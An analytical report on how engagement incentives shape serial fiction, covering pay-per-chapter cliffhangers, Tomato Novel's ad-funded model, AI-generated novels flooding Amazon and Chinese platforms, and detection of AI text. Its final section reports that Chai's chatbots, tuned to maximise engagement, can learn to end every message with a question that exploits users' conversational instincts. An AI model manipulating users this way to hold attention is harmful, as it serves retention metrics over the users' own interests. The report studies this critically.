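| Ratings once the answer arrives | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Purchases of the author's next book | Common among those who finished | Rare, even among those who finished |

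None of these signs is reliable alone. Few people will request a refund for a two-cent chapter, and ratings leave out many of the readers who quit. Returning after the ending is probably the best sign, because by then readers don't need to buy another chapter to find out what happens. An author could still defeat this test by ending the book on a cliffhanger, and researchers would then have to wait until the series finished.

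Platforms that sell by the chapter already have most of this information. Over six months, the readers in Zhao and colleagues' study started an average of 7.7 new books and finished 3.5, and the platform recorded where they stopped and what they bought next. Linking those records to each chapter's type of ending would answer the question much better than another survey.

Paying at each break is also useful to some readers. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhang, Chan and Luo of a platform that offered both subscriptions and single chapters. Many customers paid by the chapter although a subscription would have cost them much less, which is consistent with people deliberately limiting how much they read. For readers who do this, a payment page is a reminder to stop, and a cliffhanger just before it makes the reminder easier to ignore.

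### Bundles, complete books and rewards for finishing

The merged e-books are the nearest thing to a tested remedy for readers tired of constant breaks, and they seem to have improved reviews and later purchases. Selling the complete book removes the wait. In Zhao and colleagues' data, readers who started a book after its last chapter had appeared were the most likely to buy all of it, though some may have chosen it because it already had a good reputation. When Amazon closed Vella, it urged writers to republish their serials as ordinary e-books but didn't report how those books sold.

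Platforms may have little financial reason to offer complete books, even if readers would prefer them. The simulations predict that releasing everything at once would reduce revenue by 14% or 18%, depending on the version of the study, mainly because people would visit less often. These estimates leave out new customers who might join to read whole stories without waiting.

Authors can also resolve something in every episode and invite readers back "without coercion", as a post on Ream's blog advises. This is sensible for authors who want a lasting audience, but the post gives no evidence that it improves retention. The drop in sales at section ends suggests that resolving something each time could lose them some readers in the short term.

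No one seems to have published a test of rewards for finishing a serial. GoodNovel's monthly bonus depends on how much an author writes, not on whether anyone reaches the end. A bonus for each reader who finished would make endless delay less profitable, because the author would have to end the story to collect it. But it would also favour short books and hurried endings, and click farms could fake finished reads as easily as started ones.

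## Tomato Novel and free fiction paid for by advertising

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched Tomato Novel, known in Chinese as Fanqie, in April 2019. Reading is free, but advertisements appear between pages, and authors receive a share of the advertising income, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance bets on free web novels*. Because readers don't pay for chapters, a cliffhanger doesn't lead up to a payment page, and authors instead need a great many people to keep turning pages.

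Tomato Novel had about 10 million daily users after a year and 28 million by October 2020. In February 2026 it had about 260 million monthly users, more than any other reading app in China. The 260 million figure comes from the data company QuestMobile and is cited in an article on Tomato's contracts by the business column Shangye Shujupai (2026). The column also cites a report that the app's revenue passed 45 billion yuan in 2025. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences valued the whole market for reading web fiction at 50.2 billion yuan that year. Tomato Novel's reported revenue would be about nine-tenths of that, so the two figures probably count different things.

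Few authors made a living from Tomato at first. In September 2020 it had 60,000 writers, about 10,000 of them under contract, and only 367 earned more than 10,000 yuan a month. Its authors now earn money from licensing as well as advertising. Ziniu News (2026), reporting on Tomato's creators' conference that November, says that their combined income from licensing stories for short dramas and animated comics had passed 200 million yuan in a single month.

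### From a test audience to an income

Xie Sipeng, then Tomato's chief editor, said in a talk at Peking University in October 2020 that personalised recommendations made users "more willing to click, stay and read". Tomato also told the South China Morning Post that its authors could earn well because of ByteDance's recommendation algorithm. On these accounts, an author's income depends on recommendations, which are meant to keep users reading. Neither statement shows how much weight the algorithm gives to clicks, reading time or finished books.

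Shangye Shujupai describes the route a new author could take until October 2026. The author applied for a contract after 20,000 characters, roughly seven chapters, and could ask for the book to be recommended after 80,000. Meanwhile, the author could change the plot in response to readers' clicks and comments and whether they came back for new chapters. According to its app-store description, reposted by Mergeek, Tomato's writing app provides daily data on chapter read rates, traffic and reader interaction.

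Suppose a platform tests two new novels on 1,000 readers each. The first opens with a public humiliation and a secret fortune; 500 readers get past chapter three and 100 finish. The second starts slowly; only 300 get past chapter three, but 200 finish. If the platform decides after chapter three, it will recommend the first novel more widely, even though twice as many people finish the second. The first author then gets more readers and more advertising income. The second author can see from the daily figures that the opening lost readers, and has an incentive to speed it up. The platform would choose the second novel if it used completion rates, but it would have to wait months for them.

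Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, modeled how a platform would distribute attention to maximize advertising revenue. The platform would filter out the least able creators, show middling ones only to people interested in their subject, and show the most able creators' work widely, even to people it suits less well. The model is about social media, but it suggests that a lot could depend on an early test of a writer's ability. A platform that judged novelists by their first chapters could easily put a slow starter in the wrong group.

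Platforms that charge for chapters also watch early retention. The novelist He Shou, who releases several days' chapters at once when readers lose interest, told Xinmin Weekly that one of his books had stalled at 500 saves. His editor pointed out that more than 230 people were following every update, and he kept going because a recommendation could bring in more readers like them. The novelist Ji Yueren, who averages 100,000 buyers per chapter, avoids looking at the data because he thinks it would interfere with his writing.

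On October 12, 2026, Tomato ended the live test for beginners, partly to keep out mass-produced AI books. Authors at its two lowest levels must now finish a new book, of at least 150,000 or 300,000 characters, before they can apply for a contract. They can apply three times per book and can't change the text after signing. Authors complained on social media that they would be writing for months without pay and couldn't abandon a failing book early. But the rule also stops beginners from adjusting their plots to daily figures. Authors one level higher may still sign while the book is in progress, so comparing their openings with those of beginners would give some idea of how much the live figures influence authors.

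### Openings, pace and plot

The evidence of how such pressure has changed the books is mostly testimony. The literary scholar Qiu Xiaodan (2026) argues that web fiction platforms turn commercial goals into click rates, completion rates and average reading time, and that authors write to suit these metrics. The premise, the hero's special advantage and a violent conflict all have to appear in the "golden three chapters" at the start. Qiu describes Tomato's fiction as fast, highly emotional and full of gratifying moments. Some platforms that find readers through video apps have also produced formulaic stories with titles such as "The War God Returns to Find His Daughter Living in a Kennel".

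Tomato's early advertising used the same style. In one 50-second trailer, lightning gives superhuman powers to a browbeaten son-in-law. His mother-in-law ridicules him, then kneels to apologise when a television broadcast reveals that he is a billionaire. Xie said these trailers worked because they made the story's conflict clear. A novel that takes ten chapters to establish its conflict would be hard to advertise this way.

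However, Qiu argues from selected examples. The classic case of the golden three chapters is *Battle Through the Heavens*, which Qidian sold by the chapter a decade before Tomato existed, and an author who needs readers to start paying also needs a quick opening. Qiu adds that Tomato's audience prefers easy reading, so that taste may explain some of the pace. Qiu also says that personalised recommendation can help an unusual book reach its scattered readers.

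At Tomato's November conference, the novelist Liuge Hulu said that a slow start often drives readers away, but that a faster pace needn't mean less depth and that no template works forever, according to DoNews (2026). Some newer fantasy novels deal with jobs and making a living, and readers have taken to stories about ordinary people who run restaurants or fish ponds. This testimony comes from a successful author at the platform's own event, which didn't feature authors whose slow openings had failed the test.

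Some of Tomato's successes do fit his account. *Mao Xing Langye*, a novel full of classical scholarship, has had more than 18 million reads, although it came out of a writing contest that Tomato ran with the National Library and may have benefited from the publicity. Very long novels have succeeded as well. Li (2026), reporting on the Beijing book fair for the Yangcheng Evening News, mentions one of 3.7 million characters that attracted more than 10 million readers. Its author averaged about 5,300 characters a day for 694 days.

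Advertising may no longer be the main influence on plots. Another novelist at the conference, Kongliu, said that companies that adapt novels want a distinctive story with an established following and room for invention. Kongliu advised authors to protect the complete plot and the main pleasures it gives readers. An author who writes a fast, conflict-heavy novel today may be thinking of a short-drama producer. Tomato seems to want more variety than its recommendations have produced, since it has promised resources worth more than 1 billion yuan in 2027 for stories with new subjects, premises and styles.

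### The authors' revolt at China Literature

Free apps had begun to worry the paid platforms before Tomato opened. According to TechNode's *Who owns "internet literature"?*, the number of paying readers in China fell from 420 million to 330 million between early 2018 and late 2019, while the number with free accounts rose from 50 million to 250 million. Free reading therefore gained more than twice as many people as paid reading lost. China Literature's online revenue, which came mostly from paying readers, fell by 3.1% in 2019 after growing by 9.7% the year before.

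In April 2020 Tencent, China Literature's largest shareholder, replaced the company's founding managers with its own executives. On April 28 authors began protesting a new contract that would have removed the paywall, and with it their subscription royalties. The contract also let the platform license their stories for film and television without asking them. TechNode reports that millions of authors stopped updating their serials. That number is hard to believe as a count of working writers, because most of the 8.1 million registered authors were hobbyists. Still, the protest was large enough to make the company retreat.

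On June 3 China Literature replaced the single contract with three versions. Authors could choose which adaptation rights to grant and whether the platform could offer their books free. Hou Xiaonan, the company's new president, denied that the company had been planning to make everything free. But Caixin's *Tencent-Backed China Literature Appeases Authors With New Contracts* (2020) pointed out that the contracts didn't specify what an author who agreed to free reading would earn. Tencent said it would share the profits on terms agreed with authors. Several authors told Caixin that the new contracts had more or less settled their concerns, while others still worried about the free model.

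The dispute shows that authors with paying readers had something to bargain with. An author who started on Tomato had no subscription income to protect. The dispute doesn't show how authors would have reacted to free reading alone, because they were also defending their adaptation rights.

### A study of a platform that added advertising

Letting authors choose is fairer to them, but it makes the effects of free reading harder to study. Authors with few buyers have the most to gain from going free, so a simple comparison would make free books look less engaging even if advertising did no harm. In *Unveiling the Cost of Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by using a policy change at a leading web-novel platform as a natural experiment. They didn't arrange the change, but they could use it to compare writers with and without the new business model.

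Writers generally produced less under the advertising model. Readers also engaged less with them, and the researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much the second change contributed to the first. The method divides the effect in two:

total change in output = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is the effect of the advertising model on readers' engagement, and *b* is the effect of engagement on how much a writer produces. If advertising reduced an author's comments by ten a chapter, and each lost comment led the author to write 20 fewer characters, the fall in engagement would account for a drop of 200 characters. Zhang and colleagues found that lower engagement led to lower output, and that engagement with writers fell significantly among readers who used the advertising-funded books.

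They attribute the fall to sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. A reader who has paid for 100 chapters may continue, and take an interest in the author, partly to avoid wasting the money, while one who has paid nothing can drop the book without regret.

This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same pattern. Full-page advertisements may interrupt readers just when they would have commented. Free books may attract people who rarely comment, although that can't explain a fall in comments from existing readers. Or authors may have cut back first, leaving readers with less to discuss.

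Authors could also have written less because they earned less. By the earlier arithmetic, an author receives about 0.045 yuan from each buyer of a 3,000-character chapter, or 45 yuan from 1,000 buyers. If advertising brought in 0.005 yuan per reader, the author would need 9,000 readers to earn as much. An author whose audience tripled to 3,000 would earn only 15 yuan, and might reasonably write less even if the comments were friendly.

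A platform could separate most of these explanations with an experiment on readers who have all just agreed to buy the next 20 chapters of the same book. It would charge a third of them as usual, give another third the chapters free, and give the rest the chapters free with advertisements. Each explanation predicts a different result, compared with the readers who pay:

| Explanation | Engagement when free, without advertisements | Engagement when free, with advertisements |
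|---|---|---|
| Readers who have paid don't want to waste the money | Lower | Lower |
| Advertisements interrupt reading | Unchanged | Lower |
| Free books attract less committed readers | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Authors publish less | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last two predict no difference because every reader in the experiment was willing to pay and gets the same chapters.

Even if the sunk-cost explanation is right, lower output doesn't necessarily mean worse fiction. Some of the missing text may have been padding, since the platform used to sell text by length. And if readers of paid books keep reading partly to justify what they have spent, retention on paid platforms overstates how much they enjoy the story.

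### What a purchase and a minute of reading reveal

Chapter prices don't support treating a purchase as a more serious judgement than time spent reading. A 3,000-character chapter costs 0.09 yuan and takes about six minutes to read at 500 characters a minute. If the reader values an hour at 20 yuan, those six minutes are worth 2 yuan, more than twenty times the price of the chapter. Someone who keeps reading a free novel is then giving up far more in time than a paying reader gives up in money, though the same six minutes may be worth almost nothing on a crowded train.

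Payment and reading time differ more in their timing. A reader buys a chapter before seeing it, whereas reading time tracks interest page by page and stops when the reader gives up. But people can also keep reading out of habit when no payment page interrupts them. Payment leaves out readers who would enjoy the book but can't or won't pay, and Tomato reaches many of them.

Purchases made after the ending are again better evidence, and on Tomato that can mean buying the printed edition of a story already read for free. By June 2026 the suspense novel *Ten Days' End* had attracted more than 99 million readers on Tomato and sold more than 3 million printed copies, according to Li. By November it had sold more than 4 million. The romance *Xuyi Zhufeng* had 36 million readers, and its first printed volume sold more than 120,000 copies in six months. Based on the June figures, *Ten Days' End* had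 sold about three copies for every hundred readers, while *Xuyi Zhufeng* sold about one for every three hundred. The comparison is rough because the books had different numbers of volumes and were on sale for different lengths of time, and some buyers had probably never used the app. But a ninefold gap suggests that two books can both attract enormous audiences while differing greatly in how many people want to keep a copy.

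ByteDance has also tried charging readers directly. Its app Hongzhu Gushi offered ad-free fiction for 25 yuan a month and closed in August 2026, eight months after it opened. Readers may not have thought the stories were worth the money, or may have seen no reason to pay when Tomato was free.

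## AI-written novels in markets that pay for reading

Padding, ghostwriting and click farms all take money or work for each extra paid page. A language model can now produce a full-length novel for almost nothing, so a publisher who wants more paid pages can publish more books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, mention a romance author using the name Coral Hart who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies a novel, which would be a good return if each novel took an afternoon to produce instead of months.

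### Publishing many books and keeping what sells

Suppose a novel costs $2,000 to commission from a ghostwriter or $20 to generate, and suppose five in every hundred earn $1,000 each and the rest earn nothing. A publisher would lose $195,000 on a hundred ghostwritten novels but make $3,000 on a hundred generated ones, and would also learn which five premises readers wanted. The next hundred could be sequels to those five and variations on them.

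This is a form of selection on engagement, although nobody has trained a model on it. It works much like best-of-N sampling, with the market in place of the reward model. If each book has an independent 1% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit among *N* books is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

The chance of at least one success is 1% for one book, 63% for a hundred and 87% for two hundred, even though the average book is no better. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot's user never sees the rejected replies, but here the other 95 novels stay in the shop, where readers have to look past them.

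A publisher can shorten the search for a popular novel by starting from one that readers have already chosen. In June 2026 more than 1,200 Chinese web novelists signed an open letter against plagiarism, especially "article spinning", in which AI rewrites an existing novel in new words. An industry analyst quoted in *Chinese web writers stand up against AI plagiarism to protect originality* (Ji, 2026) said that AI models could break down a plot and reword the text within seconds.

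Other authors use AI only after passing a platform's early tests. *AI가 쓴 소설, AI가 가려낸다…웹소설 시장의 역설* (김, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes free Chinese web novels whose authors write the first ten or so chapters themselves to win a contract and a recommendation, then leave the rest to AI and start another book. A reader who had used Tomato Novel for five years complained of recent novels that open well but later have incoherent plots, unresolved foreshadowing and inconsistent characters. A platform that chooses books by early retention would miss these problems because they appear later.

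### Sales of AI-written novels on Amazon

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how well such books sell. They drew a random sample of self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles that had never ranked among the top 1.5 million. They obtained the full text of 14,419 novels and matched them with daily sales figures up to June 2026 from a large publisher. The AI detector Pangram divided each chapter into passages and labelled them. The researchers counted a novel as having substantial AI text if more than 25% of its passages were flagged. None of the novels included a statement on whether it contained AI text.

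The table covers each novel's sales from pre-orders to 90 days after release.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of novels | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The average novel with substantial AI text therefore sold worse than the others. But the 12.1% covers a period in which these novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. They also made up 31% of the latest newcomers to the top 25 in each genre, although this ranking includes only novels in the sample and isn't Amazon's own chart.

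A few AI-written novels did extremely well. Before Amazon took its share, the most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000.

Most authors who tried AI did not start publishing faster. Of 824 author names that had released a novel with substantial AI text, 311 published more books per month afterwards. Of the 385 that released more such novels, 287 published faster, but this group is skewed towards high output because it includes only those who published again. The most prolific published dozens of books a year, nearly all with substantial AI text.

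Readers' choices may also favour familiar wording. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI novels, 37.7% in the 50 top earners without detected AI text, and 19.1% in a group of novels recognised by literary prizes. Among the AI novels, the better sellers contained more of them. The other bestsellers showed no clear trend, but the difference between the two groups' trends could be due to chance. The measure can't show that a novel copied any particular book.

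### Whether AI books reduce other authors' income

Chakrabarty and colleagues call it "dilution" when the supply of cheap books grows faster than the sales and top ranks available to them, so that the average book gets less. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the cumulative number of novels in their data grew 38.3-fold, while the number that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold.

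These figures exaggerate the change because the data include only novels released since January 2023, and so begin with very few novels. If the same number of novels had appeared every quarter, the total would still have grown thirteenfold. Revenue per novel would probably have fallen too, since older novels tend to sell less than new ones.

Comparing novels over the same length of time after release avoids this problem. Among novels without detected AI text, revenue per selling title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of the eight genres. Poorly selling AI books can't have lowered these averages, which exclude them. The exception was the genre of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Revenue per selling title there rose by 35%.

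This is the best evidence for dilution, but it is a correlation. Readers may have turned to fantasy for reasons unrelated to AI, and one exception among eight genres can't rule that out. Revenue per novel also rose in 2024 before it fell, which a steady influx of AI books doesn't obviously explain.

The share of top-25 places held by novels without AI text was about 88% where AI books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Some of that difference would exist even if every novel had the same chance of success, because AI novels would take more places as their numbers grew.

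Novels without AI text also had a smaller lead over those with substantial AI text in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited. The lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that AI novels there compete for the same pool of borrows. The lead may also be smaller because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. The researchers don't treat the difference as an effect of Kindle Unlimited, because the sales data don't separate page reads from purchases and the study compares small groups of genres that differ in many other ways.

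The payment rules limit the harm to other authors' income, because an AI novel that nobody opens takes no money from the shared fund. It may still make their books harder to find, and an AI novel that subscribers finish takes as much money as any other novel of its length.

### What the detector can miss

In tests on texts it wasn't trained on, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI ones. If the 0.04% rate applies to each passage, and a human-written novel has 200 passages, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%. Some novels in the "up to 25%" group may contain no AI text. A human-written novel would need more than 50 false flags to reach the top group, which is very unlikely unless the detector keeps flagging the author's style as AI.

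A flag is harder to interpret. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted every passage that the detector didn't label as human-written, which could include an author's own prose after heavy AI editing. The detector also can't determine whether AI supplied the plot or whether an author rewrote a generated draft by hand, so a result of "no AI text" doesn't mean that the author worked without AI.

The choice of 25% as the dividing line matters less, because the AI group's share of sales is smaller than its share of titles at 10% and 50% too. With the line at 10%, the group has 24.9% of the titles and 16.1% of the sales. At 50%, it has 15.0% of the titles and 7.9% of the sales.

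### More books, most of them little used

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel estimate from Amazon's search results that new e-book releases, including non-fiction, rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon said its internal figures did not show that much growth but wouldn't share them, according to an article excerpted by FlowingData (2026). Registrations of self-published books partly support the estimate. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 38.7% increase in 2025, to more than 3.5 million, but many e-books are never registered.

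Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 e-books through Pangram. The share containing AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. This is far above the 20% that Chakrabarty and colleagues found, partly because it counts any detected AI text and includes books that hardly sold. It also includes non-fiction, where growth was fastest. Monthly releases of travel books peaked in 2025 at nine times their 2022 peak.

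The economists measured how much people used a book by its number of customer ratings. Among books in the same category and month of release, they estimate that those with AI text will receive 61% fewer ratings over six years. Most of this gap comes from differences between authors, since slightly more than a third of it remained when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted few readers, were more likely to use AI. The comparison leaves out authors with more than ten books, so it provides little evidence about the most prolific producers.

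This pattern strengthens the evidence for dilution. If weaker authors move to AI, the remaining authors in the "no AI text" group should be stronger than before and earn more per book. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that this group earned less in most genres.

Adding many books can improve readers' choices even if the new books are worse on average, because a few of them will be good. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this by comparing 200,000 books whose quality follows a bell curve with a million whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower. The 20,000th-best book is better in the larger group, at 1.55 standard deviations above the smaller group's average instead of 1.28. The 200th-best is about the same, at 3.04 instead of 3.09. The data show a similar pattern in categories where releases grew faster. The top 200 books each month were no more widely used than before, but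 lower-ranked books were used more widely.

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates of how much readers gain from AI have shrunk as they revised their paper. They measure the gain in consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond its price. In the first version, from January 2026, they estimated that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. In the May version, they used AI detection to compare all the books released in a year with the human-written ones alone, and estimated a gain of about 7% for 2025. The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), says only that AI books raised surplus "modestly".

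Even that modest gain depends on how the model works. In its simplest form, surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is a book's appeal and the sum includes every book on sale. Each extra book adds a positive amount, however bad it is, so the total can't fall. The formula includes no cost for searching through books that nobody wants. Appeal here also means whatever leads people to buy a book, so a novel with a clever cover and a disappointing ending can score well.

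Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before the AI boom have published more books since, and have kept publishing books without AI text at a steady rate. This is compatible with dilution, because authors can keep publishing while earning less per book, at least for a time. Neither research team had data on how many pages people read, so we don't know whether readers finish AI novels as often as others.

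### What people ask a chatbot to write

Readers can also have a chatbot write a story instead of buying one. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations with two free chatbots, recorded with users' consent between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34% included a request for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play. Almost half of those conversations involved fan fiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

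Two percent of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of conversations involving fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The chatbots required no account and were hosted on a site for AI developers, so their users probably weren't typical. The models are also several generations old now.

Some people requested nearly the same story again and again, occasionally for months. In more than 30 conversations, one user asked for a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user changed a few details each time. Return visits alone don't show whether such users were satisfied. Gupta and colleagues think many of them enjoy the variations, but acknowledge that some may be dissatisfied with what they got.

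Users often asked for familiar plots, such as romances, vampire stories and happy endings. No author here was paid by the page or chapter, so payment can't be the only reason popular fiction is repetitive. But the users had presumably learned their tastes from existing books, including some written for platforms that pay for engagement.

Chatbots may also make cliffhangers less effective at holding readers. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan-fiction author who released a chapter every two weeks and was hurt to discover that a devoted reader had been pasting each one into ChatGPT to get a version of the next.

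### Disclosure and upload limits at Amazon

Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated a book's text, even if they then edited it heavily. They don't have to report using AI as an assistant. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, Amazon doesn't show customers this information, so the rule can't help them choose a book.

A public label would be more useful, but it would give authors a reason to lie. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites 13 experiments in which people trusted work less once they learned that AI was involved, so an honest author would probably lose sales to one who kept quiet. Most readers couldn't catch the lie, because people usually do little better than chance at identifying AI text. However, people who use language models for writing every day can be very good at it.

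Reviews don't solve the problem either. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling non-fiction books on Amazon and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. Half the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars. Some reviewers pointed to specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing.

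Amazon could check authors' declarations with a detector. If 150,000 human-written books appeared each month and the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of them, that would be 60 books, few enough for people to review. The error rate might rise once labels affected sales, because authors would have more reason to disguise generated text. A label backed by such checks and a proper appeal still seems a better remedy than one that relies on authors' honesty alone.

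Amazon's other measure, introduced in September 2023, limits each author to three new titles per day. That allows 1,095 books a year, more than five times as many as Coral Hart reportedly published. About 3,300 accounts publishing at the limit could supply all 300,000 new releases in a month. The limit may stop someone from uploading hundreds of files in an afternoon, but it does almost nothing to prevent dilution.

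A limit of two new novels a month would restrict the most prolific producers while still allowing romance authors to publish every 30 days. Amazon would have to exempt older books that authors upload and stop people from opening extra accounts. Even then, thousands of people each publishing one AI novel a month could crowd the market.

### Rejections and removals in China

Tomato Novel allows authors to use AI but acts against what it considers crude work, including confused sentences, illogical plots, meaningless padding and unoriginal content. In June 2026, 김 reports, it refused contracts for more than 100,000 low-quality books and acted against more than 40,000 others that were of low quality or broke its rules. Other reports give 104,000 rejections and nearly 150,000 removals for the month. The removal figure probably combines the refused contracts with the other 40,000 books. If so,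 it is too high, because refusing a contract doesn't necessarily remove a book from the site.

Refusing contracts is still a sensible way to discourage mass production, because Tomato can withhold income without proving who wrote the book. A novel must also pass up to three quality reviews before Tomato will recommend it, and one that fails has little chance of reaching readers. Tomato penalised only 855 accounts in June, some permanently, so it relied far more on judging books than on banning people.

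Editors can't read everything that authors submit, so Tomato uses AI to assess a book's quality and whether AI wrote it. The system's error rate is unknown. One author, whose two previous novels had won contracts on the day of application, had a new one refused and suspects that the system mistook it for low-quality AI writing. Some human authors now worry about how to avoid sounding like AI. The detector's score has become another proxy to write for, and changing a novel's style to improve its score doesn't necessarily make the novel better.

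Tomato also limits how many characters an author can publish in a day and checks authors' identities. Without the checks, the limit would be of little use, because someone with 50 accounts could publish a million characters a day even if the cap were 20,000. But a low cap would restrict human authors who release several days' chapters at once, and it wouldn't stop an author from using AI to write later chapters and publishing them at a normal pace.

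Other platforms are stricter about the use of AI itself. Editors at Qidian and Qimao have reportedly told authors not to use AI in their writing at all, while Jinjiang, a site known for romance, limits what authors may use it for. A complete ban is hard to enforce because an outline or a plot twist from a chatbot leaves no reliable trace in the finished prose. Tomato's standard is closer to what readers complain about, but it requires judging quality, and no platform has shown it can do that reliably for 100,000 books a month.

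Tomato's October rule requires beginners to finish a book before applying for a contract. This addresses the trick of writing a good opening and generating the rest, because reviewers can now check whether the whole plot is coherent. But the rule mainly burdens human authors, who must work for months without pay. A language model can produce a novel of the required length in a day, and its user can submit another if Tomato rejects it.

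Chinese regulators have also begun to address incentives in the neighbouring market for microdramas, which are very short serials. According to Landymore (2026), in *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas*, AI now generates most microdramas, and the broadcasting regulator called for an end to cash rewards for watching them after removing nearly 500,000.

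## Chatbots and story generators tuned to hold attention

A publisher who releases a hundred AI-written novels has to wait weeks to learn which five of them readers wanted, but a chatbot company learns within minutes whether a user answered the last message, and it can use millions of such records to choose the next one. Chai, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published the first detailed account of doing this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Its language model, GPT-J, had six billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, but the experiments are still worth studying because Chai tried several proxies for engagement on the same app and reported what each one did.

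### How Chai chose its replies

Chai started with a version of GPT-J further trained on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. It then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to label them would have been expensive, and Chai argued on its blog that the labels would have been inaccurate because engagement is harder to judge than correctness.

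Chai didn't have to pay for labels because users were already producing them by using the app. It served more than 70 million replies a day, and users asked for a new version of about 20% of them, edited 3% and gave star ratings to 1%. Chai also knew which reply came last in each conversation. Its main label marked a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least *K* more messages. An average conversation had about 11 replies, so with *K* = 1 it supplied about ten examples of engaging replies and one of an unengaging reply. A second label marked a reply as good if the user didn't ask for another version, and a third used the star ratings.

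A small reward model learned to predict the label from the recent conversation and a candidate reply. GPT-J generated four candidate replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling.

Chai tested each reward model by assigning some users to a chatbot that used it and others to the same chatbot without it. The first test lasted about twelve hours and measured the average number of messages a user sent per session. Reward models that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Chai's main goal was day-30 retention, the share of new users who sent at least one message on the thirtieth day.

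Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added only about 5. Choosing among 16 candidate replies lengthened conversations more than choosing among four, but it cost more and took longer, and each extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Chai used four candidates for most of its tests.

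### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues' summary reports that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The two figures come from different tests. In the 30-day test that produced the retention figure, conversations grew by only 16.8%. That test compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
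|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Each retention figure has an error margin of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. A request for another version is close to a complaint, and avoiding complaints seems to have mattered more for retention a month later than prolonging the conversation. Similarly, readers of long e-book episodes in *To Split or to Merge* read fewer words but bought more afterwards.

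The continuation label is flawed because every conversation ends, so some reply is always penalized. A user who stops because the story reached a satisfying end produces the same label as one who stops out of boredom. Zhao and colleagues found that web-novel readers were slightly more likely to stop where a section of the plot ended. A reward model trained on Chai's label could therefore learn to give lower scores to replies that resolve any part of a story.

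The retention gains are also relative. If 10% of new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% rise means about 13% did. Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rate, and their paper has the placeholder "X%" in place of one of the other results.

They also did not measure whether users were satisfied with the month as a whole, regretted the time they spent or came to any harm. Someone who returns on day 30 may love the app or may have trouble staying away from it. The star ratings came closest to measuring users' opinions, but 84% of them were the maximum four stars, so they provided little information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

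### Replies that end in questions

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, and two of his engineers discussed the ethics of this kind of training in May 2025 on MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored. According to a published summary of the episode, a chatbot trained to maximise engagement can start to end every message with a question, which exploits people's conversational instincts. The summary gives no figures, and the hosts acknowledged that some of their discussion of possible harms was cut from the episode.

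Best-of-N sampling could produce this habit even if the language model never changed. Suppose 30% of the candidate replies end in a question and the reward model always scores those higher. The chance that the user sees a question is then

1 − 0.7ᴺ

With one candidate it is 30%, with four it is 76%, and with sixteen it is 99.7%.

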